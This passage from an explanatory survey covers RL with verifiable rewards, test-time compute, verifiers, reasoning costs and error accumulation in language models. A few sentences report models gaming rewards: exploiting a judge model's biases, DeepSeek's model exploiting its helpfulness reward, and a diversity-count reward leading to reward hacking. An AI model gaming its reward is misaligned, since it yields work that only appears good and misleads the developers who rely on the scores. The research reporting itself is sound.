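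### Correct answers from wrong reasoning

A base model may get credit for lucky answers when k is large. A program guessing at random among the 1,000 allowed AIME answers would be right at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Models guess much better than that because they can often rule out most of the possible answers.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. There were too many chains to check by hand, so they had a small DeepSeek reasoning model judge each one several times. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with a version trained by RLVR. On final answers alone, the base model caught up as usual. Under the stricter measure,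 the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was especially clear on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data ended.

The result did not hold on every benchmark. On two easier ones, the base model soon produced correct reasoning too, so training made less difference. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement.

The hand checks by Yue and colleagues suggest the opposite. They read the chains behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model could still solve. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, leaving out one ambiguous case, the base model had one for five of six and the trained model for four of six. They also removed AIME problems that a model could occasionally answer correctly without working, and the curves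 looked much the same on the remaining 18. The hand-checked samples are very small, but a person read the chains. Wen and colleagues covered far more chains, using a judge whose verdicts sometimes contradicted each other, and tested a larger model with a different training recipe. The two sets of results are hard to reconcile without running both checks on the same models.

Yue and colleagues also found the reversal in programming. Lucky guesses cannot explain it there, because a solution has to pass a set of tests and a guess almost never does. But Wen and colleagues cite another group whose trained model kept its lead on a newer set of programming problems, so the evidence from code is mixed too.

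Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that GRPO favours sound reasoning even though its reward depends only on the final answer. The proof assumes that a sound chain is more likely than an unsound one to reach the right answer. Suppose sound chains are right 90% of the time, unsound chains are right 10% of the time, and a fifth of all chains are sound. The average reward is then 0.26, and the average advantage is about +1.46 for sound chains and −0.36 for unsound ones, so training will tend to make sound chains more common.

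This result helps explain why rewarding answers works at all, but it doesn't count against Yue and colleagues. It describes sound chains becoming more frequent on problems where the model already produces some, which is what they call selection.

Wen and colleagues labelled a training problem hard if the base model failed it in all 64 attempts, and accuracy on these hard problems rose during training. This rise may not reflect new ability, because 64 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 4%. The base model might have solved many of these problems with a few hundred attempts.

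### Whether longer training helps

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a training recipe from Nvidia, is the best-known attempt to show that earlier experiments stopped too soon. Its developers suspected that those experiments had covered only one subject, such as mathematics, and had ended before the model could explore. ProRL periodically resets the reference copy of the model to keep the model in training exploring over a long run.

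Wu and colleagues, four of whom co-wrote ProRL, tested two ProRL models and several others. They recorded whether each model got at least one correct answer to each question before and after RLVR. Most tests allowed between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question, and the OLMo test allowed 256.

| Model after RLVR | Solved before and after | Solved only after | Solved only before | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
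| ProRL v1 (1.5 billion parameters) | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL v2 (1.5 billion) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (7 billion) | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7 billion) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14 billion) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 (1 billion, mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. ProRL v2 gained 12 more than v1 and also lost 12 more, so the net loss stayed at 127. Some of these changes are noise, because a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts may solve it in one test and not in another. But noise alone would produce roughly as many gains as losses, so it can't explain 48 gains against 175 losses.

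The gains are real on some tasks. On three kinds of puzzle, including one version of colouring the points of a network, ProRL v1 kept its lead over its starting model up to the largest number of attempts tested. On another colouring task, it raised first-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, although the starting model also reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On puzzles about counting legs, ProRL v1 scored 28% on the first attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model scored 40% and ProRL v1 30%.

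This test has two limitations. ProRL started from a small Qwen model that had already learned to write long chains of thought by distillation from R1, not from a true base model, so the comparison shows what more reinforcement learning adds to a reasoning model. Wu and colleagues also scored final answers, so the objection about lucky guesses applies here too. Of the 175 questions that ProRL v2 lost, 113 came from outside mathematics, where the tests included short factual questions. If a model no longer guesses a fact correctly in a thousand tries, that is weak evidence about its reasoning.

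### How much was already in the base model

If RLVR mainly selects among existing behaviors, its results should depend heavily on what the starting model already does. Several findings fit this. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) states that RLVR gives weaker results on Llama models than on Qwen models, and cites several studies that stress the importance of mid-training, an extra training stage before reinforcement learning. In the *Re²* experiments, Wang and colleagues strengthened a restarting habit that was rare but already present in the starting model.

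Wu and colleagues also cite a 2025 result by Shao and others that RLVR can help even when the reward is noisy or spurious. A reward that carries little information about correct answers can hardly teach a model mathematics, but it could still reinforce an existing habit that happens to raise the model's score.

Part of the first-attempt gain may come from better presentation. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no worked examples, and report that the models often wrote badly formatted or meaningless replies as a result. After 150 steps of training on olympiad problems, accuracy on MATH problems rose from 34.5% to 74.4%. The base model could already solve 96% of those problems within 256 attempts, so it probably learned more about giving a usable answer than about mathematics. Wang and Zhou showed with PaLM 2 that better sampling can achieve something similar without training.

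Fine-tuning on someone else's solutions, unlike RLVR, can show a model methods that its own sampling would hardly ever produce. Yue and colleagues found that a Qwen model distilled from R1 beat its base model at every k they tested. Wu and colleagues trained one Qwen base model on the same collection of problems, once by RLVR and once by fine-tuning on examples. On Minerva, RLVR led 40.8% to 36.0% on the first attempt, but fine-tuning led 66.9% to 55.2% at 256 attempts. Fine-tuning kept or increased the number of solvable problems on all six tests, while RLVR reduced it on four.

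In these experiments, RLVR mostly makes models more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve. The models also gain a few new successes and usually lose a few rare ones. None of them has more than 32 billion parameters, and leading developers have put far more computation into this kind of training, so the balance could be different for their models.

The distinction between selecting and creating is also less clear on long problems. Suppose a solution needs 100 steps in a row and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will succeed about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises its reliability to 99% per step, it will succeed 37% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but in practice only the trained model can solve the problem. Tests made of short problems that the base model can solve in a few hundred attempts will tend to miss this kind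 of gain.

### Rewards for work that no program can check

A reward that checks only the final answer can miss bad reasoning, even in mathematics. When Wen and colleagues repeated a published training run, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time after 180 steps. Their judge still found flawed reasoning in a substantial fraction of those responses, but by then these problems provided almost no further training signal.

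Outside mathematics and programming there is often no final answer to check. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) calls this a fundamental constraint on RLVR and proposes that models learn to reason from demonstrations instead. Developers who want to keep using reinforcement learning need a substitute for the checking program:

- A judge model reads the answer and gives it a score. Training can then exploit whatever the judge wrongly likes, such as length, confidence or a particular style.
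- A rubric breaks the task into separate criteria, for example whether a medical answer mentions the main risks, and a judge model marks each one. This gives the judge easier questions. But an answer can satisfy every item on the list and still be bad, if the list leaves out something important.
- For mathematical proofs, a model can learn to write a proof and then assess it, the approach behind DeepSeekMath-V2. The obvious danger is a model that gives its own faulty proofs good marks, so something else has to reward honest assessment.

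Formal proof, where it is available, avoids the problem because a proof assistant such as Lean can automatically check every step of a proof written in its formal language. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

Having a judge read each answer several times reduces random mistakes, and Wen and colleagues report results under three ways of combining the verdicts. As an illustration, suppose a judge passes a sound chain 90% of the time and a flawed one 10% of the time, and reads each chain five times:

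| Rule for passing a chain | Sound chains passed | Flawed chains passed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one reading passes it | over 99.9% | 41% |
| Most readings pass it | 99% | 0.9% |
| Every reading passes it | 59% | 0.001% |

A majority vote looks excellent here only because the example treats the five readings as independent. In practice, the same model reading the same text tends to miss the same flaw each time. These repeated misses matter much less when the judge only measures a finished model, as it did for Wen and colleagues, than when its verdict is the reward, because training would then favour the flawed chains that get past the judge every time. DeepSeek's model exploited its helpfulness reward in a similar way.

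Even a simple, fully automatic measure can become unreliable once it is rewarded. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, wanted models to try more ideas within a single chain of thought, and used the number of different short token sequences as a rough measure of how many ideas a chain contained. In ordinary training runs, this count rose almost in step with chain length, and accuracy improved as chains grew longer. But new wording can raise the count without adding a new idea, and rewarding the count directly led to reward hacking.

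An indirect reward worked better. It penalised wrong answers that were shorter than a target length, which pushed the model to keep going when it had not solved the problem. It also penalised heavy repetition, to stop the model from padding its text. Correct answers earned no bonus for length. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4% on tasks like those in training and 2.7% on others.

### How far training on mathematics carries over

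The lack of a reward for tasks without checkable answers would matter less if reasoning skills learned on checkable problems carried over to them. The smaller gain on unfamiliar tasks in that experiment suggests that some of the benefit carries over, but there is little evidence that it extends to more distant subjects.

The trained model that kept its lead on AIME showed no improvement on Minerva, even though both tests consist of technical questions with definite answers. Wen and colleagues think this is because the model had trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, whereas Minerva contains a lot of physics and its answers take many forms. If a change of subject and answer format is enough to cancel the benefit, such training may not improve a model's legal advice or its choice of research questions.

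More varied training may help models gain new abilities. Wu and colleagues found that 39 of the 48 questions ProRL v2 newly solved were outside mathematics. Newly solved questions made up 3.6% of its successes outside mathematics, compared with 0.7% in mathematics. That could be because the starting model had already been trained heavily on mathematics and had less left to learn. But a program could also check the answers to most of the non-mathematical questions, so they are not evidence about tasks where quality is a matter of judgement.

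## Spending more computation on each question

A developer can get better answers from a trained model by letting it use more computation on each question. The model can write one longer chain of thought, or it can write many chains, with a rule for choosing among their answers. In a longer chain, later steps can build on earlier ones. Separate chains can run at the same time, so the user waits only for the slowest one, but the model can't use mistakes made in one chain to improve another.

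### Why many attempts need a way to recognise the right one

As explained earlier, a model that solves a problem with probability p in each independent attempt has

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt is correct with probability p = 0.02, the chance that at least one of k = 100 independent attempts is correct is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 0.87. On average, two of the hundred answers are correct. But a user who can't tell which answers are correct can only pick one at random, which has the same 2% chance of being right as a single attempt.

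Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how far repeated attempts can go, drawing up to 10,000 per problem. They did not put the observed success rate straight into the formula above, because on average that gives too low a figure. If C of N samples are correct, the chance that a random k of them include a correct one is

$$1 - \binom{N-C}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

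With one correct sample out of four and k = 2, this gives 0.50, compared with 0.44 from the simpler formula.

The gains were large, especially for weak models. Pythia-160M, with only 160 million parameters, solved 0.27% of MATH problems on the first attempt and 57% within 10,000 attempts. (Some of these solutions were probably lucky guesses, since only the final answers were checked.) With a 0.27% chance on every problem, the model would have solved practically all of them within 10,000 attempts, so its chance on many problems must have been far lower.

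Such gains are usable when a program can check the answers. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs that come with tests, a DeepSeek coding model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. On MATH, where no automatic check was available, Llama-3-8B solved 82.9% of problems at least once in 100 attempts and 98.4% in 10,000. Over the same increase in attempts, the best method Brown and colleagues tried for choosing one answer raised accuracy only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

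The same gap appears in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the launch post for o1. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, with 50 submissions allowed per problem. The system generated many more programs than that and chose 50 using public test cases, model-written test cases, and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, while random submission would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362 without any selection, above the gold-medal threshold, because the contest's grading identified the correct programs.

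### Voting finds the most common answer

Where no program can check the answer, the simplest rule is to take the one that the most chains reach. Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced this in 2022 under the name self-consistency, and it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM on GSM8K by about 18 points. The hope is that sound chains agree with one another while faulty ones go wrong in different ways. Some invented numbers show what happens with 100 samples when this is true and when it isn't:

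| Samples with the right answer | Samples with the most common wrong answer | Chance that at least one sample is right | Chance that the vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8% | over 99.9% | over 99% |
| 30% | 45% | over 99.9% | about 4% |
| 2% | 20% | 87% | under 0.1% |

As the number of samples grows, the vote converges on the answer the model gives most often. If the wrong answers are scattered, the right one can win with well under half the votes. If more chains reach the same wrong answer than the right one, voting does worse than a single sample, and adding samples lowers accuracy further. Accuracy over a whole test therefore levels off at the share of problems where the right answer is the most common, which fits Brown and colleagues' finding that voting stops improving after about 100 samples.

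A vote among 64 samples raised o1's accuracy from 74% to 83% on AIME 2024, but only from 77.3% to 78.0% on GPQA Diamond. Part of the difference may be that GPQA questions have four options while AIME has a thousand possible answers, so wrong answers are more likely to match on GPQA. Voting requires answers that can match exactly, which rules out essays and most proofs.

### Verifiers, step scores and tree search

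A verifier scores every attempt, and the software returns the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. This can find a correct answer that only a few chains reached. Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier in 2021 for the GPT-3 model that scored 55% on GSM8K. When a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 o1 samples per AIME problem, accuracy reached 93%, ten percentage points higher than with voting among 64 samples.

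A verifier has to be more accurate when correct answers are rarer. In the earlier problem with p = 0.02, two answers in a hundred are correct. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. It will accept about 1.9 correct answers and 4.9 wrong ones, so only 28% of the answers it accepts are correct. To raise that share to 95% while still accepting as many correct answers, it could accept only about one in a thousand wrong answers.

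A process reward model scores each step as well. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues had people label the individual steps of solutions generated by GPT-4. They used a model trained on these labels to choose among 1,860 solutions to each problem in a sample of MATH. It chose a correct solution for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for a verifier trained only on final answers and 70% for voting.

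The labels did not transfer well. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, trained a process reward model on the same data to judge solutions by Google's PaLM 2, and found that even best-of-N exploited its errors. They suspect the cause was the difference between GPT-4's solutions and PaLM 2's. They therefore generated labels automatically, by having PaLM 2 finish a solution many times from each step. If, say, 12 of 16 continuations from step 3 reach the right answer but only 2 of 16 from step 4, step 4 gets a low score. The score estimates the model's chance of success from that point rather than whether the step is valid, so a correct step towards a method the model can't carry out would also score badly.

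If the verifier scores each step, the software can drop a bad attempt before the model finishes it. In beam search, a simple kind of tree search, the model might write 16 possible first steps. The software keeps the four with the highest scores, the model writes four continuations of each, and this repeats until the solutions are complete. This saves the computation that best-of-N would spend on finishing bad attempts. However, tree search relies on the verifier at every step, so it has more chances to select steps that the verifier scores too highly. It can also discard an attempt that would have led to a good solution because its early steps scored poorly.

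Some companies have sold parallel reasoning as a premium mode. In 2025, Google released Deep Think, which explores several ideas at once before answering, and xAI released Grok 4 Heavy, which ran several agents on a question and had them compare results. In principle, combining attempts can use a good idea from a chain that reached a wrong answer, which voting can't do. The companies have published little about how the combining works, so outsiders can't tell how much it improves on simpler ways of selecting an answer.

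### Making one chain longer

OpenAI's launch post also charts o1's AIME accuracy against test-time compute. The data points lie roughly on a straight line and the compute axis is logarithmic, so each doubling of compute adds about the same number of percentage points. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated from the chart that using 100 times the compute raised o1's accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, or about nine percentage points per doubling.

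A cruder method works on a model that has already learned to write long chains. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) changed the decoding software to block the end-of-reasoning marker and add the word "Wait" when the model, s1, was about to stop reasoning. In one example, the model first counts two r's in "raspberry". After the software adds "Wait", the model rereads the question and corrects its count to three. The software could also cap the reasoning by ending it and prompting the model for its final answer.

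Forced continuation raised accuracy from 50.0% to 56.7% on AIME 2024, from 56.6% to 59.6% on GPQA Diamond, and from 92.6% to 93.0% on a sample of MATH. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain there is two more problems solved. The improvement levelled off after the software had blocked six attempts to end the reasoning, and blocking too many could send the model into repetitive loops. Muennighoff and colleagues expected longer chains to scale better than voting, because later steps can use earlier results. Their comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because they took the votes from the original Qwen model, before its training on long chains.

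Cutting off a long chain of thought can be worse than not having one. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek models on simple video games that kept running while the models reasoned. When the software cut off DeepSeek-R1's reasoning at the time limit, R1 scored 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model that answers briefly. R1 made useful moves mostly when its reasoning finished in time.

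Letting R1 finish its plan caused a different problem, because the game had changed by the time the plan was ready. Its score fell from 0.92 when the game allowed 32,000 tokens per move to 0.05 when it allowed 4,000. The most robust design ran two models at once. One planned at length while the other read the unfinished plan and chose each move in time. This design's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58. It comes closer than a single model to the psychologists' picture of two processes, although the designers had to build the division in.

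### A smaller model that thinks for longer

Extra computation at test time can substitute for a larger model, within limits. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes two. Suppose a developer could build a model M times larger, but spends the same total computation on the small one and lets it write longer answers. If $D_{train}$ is the number of training tokens and $D_{answer}$ the number of tokens the large model would generate over its lifetime, the small model can write m times as many, where

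$$m = M + 3\,\frac{D_{train}}{D_{answer}}\,(M-1)$$

For a model 14 times larger, m is about 400 if the large model would generate a tenth as many tokens as it trained on, 53 if it would generate the same number, and 18 if ten times as many. A small model that reasons for longer is therefore a better use of computation when people will ask relatively few questions.

On the MATH benchmark, Snell and colleagues compared a small PaLM 2 model, given extra computation on each question, with one about 14 times larger. The small model often did better on easy and intermediate problems. On harder problems, it did so only when the volume of questions was low, and on the hardest ones the extra computation hardly helped.

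Snell and colleagues also found that the best way to use extra computation depends on the problem's difficulty. When the model's first attempt is usually close, having it revise that attempt works well. Harder problems may need a different approach, so independent attempts or tree search are more likely to help. Choosing the method by difficulty matched the accuracy of best-of-N with about a quarter of the computation. But they estimated difficulty from 2,048 samples per problem and left the computation for those samples out of the comparison, so a real system would need to estimate difficulty with much less computation to save anything.

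Later results favour small models even more on this kind of test. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a one-billion-parameter model with well-chosen search beat a 405-billion-parameter model on a sample of MATH. The best method again depended on the model, the process reward model and the difficulty of the problem. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested eight open models on four datasets and found that no method was always best.

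Brown and colleagues found that five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the bugs in SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51. The benchmark's own tests decided whether any of the five attempts had worked, but a programmer with a new bug often has no such tests yet. They also found that, for a fixed amount of computation, Llama-3-8B solved more MATH problems than the 70-billion-parameter version, but the larger model almost always did better on competitive programming.

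### When more thinking hurts

Long chains of thought end in wrong answers more often than short ones, but this doesn't show that longer reasoning causes errors, because hard problems lead to both. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) avoids this problem by varying the amount of reasoning on the same questions. It reports tasks on which accuracy falls as models reason for longer. In one task, models must say how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, but the prompt also includes irrelevant numbers. Claude models increasingly used those numbers in their answers as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's reasoning models resisted such distractions better, but tended to apply the solution of a well-known problem to questions that only resembled it. The researchers designed these tasks to expose failures, so the results don't show how common the effect is in ordinary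 use.

On easy problems, more reasoning can also simply waste computation. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, compared small models from the Qwen family on GSM-Plus, a set of grade-school problems, and on AIME 2024. The accuracies give the share of problems on which at least one of three attempts was right:

| Model | GSM-Plus | Tokens per answer | AIME 2024 | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
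| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct (short worked answers) | 84.3% | 360 | 22.7% | 1,057 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (long chains copied from R1) | 79.4% | 590 | 46.0% | 14,195 |
| DeepScaleR (R1-Distill with further reinforcement learning) | 85.4% | 1,358 | 58.0% | 8,473 |
| When2Think (R1-Distill with a reward for economy) | 85.7% | 1,052 | 56.0% | 10,236 |

The model distilled from R1 wrote more than Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct on the easy problems and did worse, but it did far better on AIME. When2Think tries to keep the benefit on hard problems and reduce the waste on easy ones. It gives correct answers a bonus proportional to

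$$\lambda = e^{-\alpha T/\tau}$$

where T is the length of the answer, τ is the average length for that problem, and α is roughly 0.9 times a reference model's success rate on it. For a problem that the reference model always solves, halving the answer from its usual length raises λ from 0.41 to 0.64. For one it solves 10% of the time, λ rises only from 0.91 to 0.96, so there is little reward for stopping early. A correct answer with no written reasoning gets the full bonus.

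When2Think scored ten points higher on AIME 2024 than its starting model and used 28% fewer tokens. But DeepScaleR, which trained on the same problems without When2Think's reward, scored about as well with even fewer tokens, so much of the gain may come from further training in general. On the easy problems in GSM-Plus, where using fewer tokens would be better, When2Think used 78% more than its starting model, though it also became more accurate.

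### Dividing effort among several questions

A harder test of judgement is to give a model several questions and one budget for all of them. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven Qwen and DeepSeek models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems, each worth a stated number of points, with one limit on reasoning tokens for each exam. The models could answer in any order and skip questions. A good strategy would start with questions that offer many points for little work.

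The models mostly worked through the questions in the order they appeared on the page, with a correlation of 0.68 between the two orders (1 would mean identical orders, and 0 no relation). The number of tokens they used on a question was almost unrelated to how many points it was worth. In the 20-question exams, the five open models that the researchers ran themselves did substantial work on only 40% of the questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on 23% and wrote nothing on 69%.

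The models used more tokens on harder questions, but the correlation fell from 0.33 in exams with 5 questions to 0.11 in exams with 20. Fan and colleagues infer that the models use more tokens because they get stuck on hard questions, not because they plan to. Telling the models to plan their token budget spread the tokens over more questions but didn't make the models favour the valuable ones. A model may also track its token use poorly, which would make rationing difficult even with a good plan.

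Other researchers are training models to decide whether to solve or skip each question when all the questions share one limit on computation. Fan and colleagues note that one such method, ROI-Reasoning, still handles the questions in a fixed order.

### The cost of each further gain

If accuracy rises with the logarithm of computation, each equal gain in accuracy takes a fixed multiple of the computation needed for the previous one. Suppose a hundredfold increase in computation takes a model from 20% to 80%, as in Ord's estimate for o1, and an answer at 20% costs one cent. Each ten-point gain then multiplies the cost per answer by about 2.15. Going from 20% to 30% adds just over one cent, while going from 70% to 80% adds 54 cents.

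Ord warns in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that a straight line on such a chart can make expensive progress look good. He points out that brute-force sampling in Brown and colleagues' experiments produced similarly shaped lines, so the o1 chart doesn't show that o1 is more efficient than brute force, although he guesses that it is. In its most expensive setting, o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that an untrained person would solve for about $3 each.

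Ord then tried to separate what reinforcement learning adds from what longer chains add. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), he compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model that he assumes was its starting point. He estimated how well Sonnet 3.7 would do if it wrote no more than that earlier model, and attributed the rest of the improvement to longer chains:

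| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer chains | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Practice AIME problems | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longer chains used up to 30 times as many tokens, and the developer pays for them every time someone uses the model. The division of the gains between training and longer chains is partly arbitrary, however, because, as Ord says, training taught the model to make good use of such long chains. The large share credited to longer chains therefore doesn't mean that the original model could have achieved the same results just by writing more.

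Two months later, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord applied the same concern to longer work. He used a chart from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, to compare the cost of an AI agent with that of a human doing the same work. A human software engineer cost about $120 per hour. At the task length where each was cheapest, the AI models cost from $0.40 (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to $40 (o3) to do what takes a human an hour. Near the limit of what each could do, where the models fail half the time, that hourly cost rose to $13 for Grok 4, $120 for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks, and $350 for o3 on tasks of an hour and a half. Ord cautions that the sample was small and that METR's prices for the OpenAI models were estimates that may be several times too high.

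Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, accepts that harder tasks need more tokens but argues that the added cost doesn't last. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of only about three in those eight months. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability generally falls very roughly five to tenfold per year, because of smaller models, more concise reasoning and better hardware. Ord had assumed a fall of about fourfold per year. If costs fall tenfold per year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it costs $500 two years later.

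Epoch AI also has doubts about its own figures. Small models distilled from large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than on less familiar work, which would exaggerate the fall in cost, and there may be a size below which a model can't be generally capable. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used a large collection of benchmark prices and also found that the cost of a given score falls remarkably fast, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models.

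Rising spending per task doesn't always mean worse value, either. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more on the same task from doing larger tasks. An agent uses more tokens to do a day's work than an hour's, just as a person would charge more for it. Ord's hourly rates account for this by dividing cost by task length. In his small sample, the models that could do longer tasks still tended to cost more per hour.

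Ord's prices are for the newest models working at the limit of their abilities, while Epoch AI's are for a level of ability that some earlier model had already reached. A company that needs a particular task done can therefore wait for the price to fall, but one that always wants the newest abilities will keep paying the high initial price. A hardware shortage could widen the gap between these prices. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* suggests that it would make the most capable models more expensive to use, while everyday users moved to smaller models that were quickly catching up.

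## Where long reasoning fails: errors, difficulty and unfamiliar problems

A longer chain of thought gives a model more chances to make a mistake. At a debate in New York in March 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model produces each token from the ones before it.) He argued that if each step is correct with probability p and a single mistake ruins the answer, the chance of getting all n steps right is p^n. At 99% per step, the success rate is 37% over 100 steps but only about one in 23,000 over 1,000 steps.

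The same formula also supports a more hopeful conclusion. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solved it for the number of steps a model can complete with success rate s:

$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time can complete about 69 steps without an error half the time. At 99.9%, it can complete about 693. On a test of single steps, that improvement would look negligible. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two AI researchers cited in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, similarly argued in 2024 that a model with a 5% chance of failing each step will usually fail a 15-step task. They saw this as a problem of reliability.

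The conclusion therefore depends on p, and on the assumptions that p stays constant, errors are independent and the model never recovers from an error. Experiments contradict all three assumptions, and models sometimes do better and sometimes worse than the assumptions imply.

### Catching mistakes

Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right, then checks each step and repairs 90% of its errors. Its per-step accuracy rises to 99.9%. But if the check also spoils 1% of the correct steps, accuracy is 98.9%, slightly worse than with no check.

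Early models did about as badly as this second case. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues asked models such as GPT-4 to review their own answers without any hint about whether those answers were right, and accuracy tended to fall. Some earlier reports of successful self-correction had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which a user with a new question can't do.

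Training changed this. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to teach models to improve on their first answers, and R1-Zero learned to recheck its own steps during training. So the assumption that models never recover is false for reasoning models. Their recovery is still unreliable, since models in the *Re²* experiments usually did better by starting again than by continuing from a bad beginning.

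### Models misled by their own errors

To test whether p stays constant, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that mapped five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The prompt supplied all the facts and the whole plan, so a model could fail only in executing the plan.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, though the researchers counted a turn as correct whenever the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

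To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did, and larger models were no less affected. The researchers call this self-conditioning. A plausible cause is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and another mistake is likely in a text full of mistakes. For these models, p^n is too optimistic because each error makes the next more probable.

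Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct answers rather than likely continuations. Another possible reason is that the software deletes the chains of thought from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn afresh. Deleting the earlier history also helped models that don't think before answering, but telling them to check their answers helped only partly.

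Sinha and colleagues then gave models many words at once and measured how many numbers they could add in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. The last column gives the accuracy per step that would produce this result if errors were independent:

| Model | Steps in one reply | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
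| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

Without a chain of thought, even the very large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't manage more than six. These are 2025 models, and the task is easier than its length suggests because a model can add the numbers in any order or in separate groups. The results still show how quickly the length of task a model can complete grows once errors become rare.

The chance of an error also depends on where the relevant information is in the text. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, gave small models 18 documents, two of which contained the facts needed for the answer. Ministral-8B was right 29.7% of the time when both were in the first third of the text and 18.7% when both were in the middle third. With one in each, it was right 21.5% of the time, close to its accuracy for the worse position. Qwen3-8B with thinking turned on did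 about as well with all 18 documents as with only the two it needed.

### A million steps without an error

If a model makes fewer mistakes when it starts each step afresh, software can split a task into single steps and give each to a new model call. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this with the Tower of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves for n disks, or 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks.

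Each call received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned one move and the resulting position. The software drew answers until one of them was k votes ahead of every other. If an answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the vote picks the right move with probability

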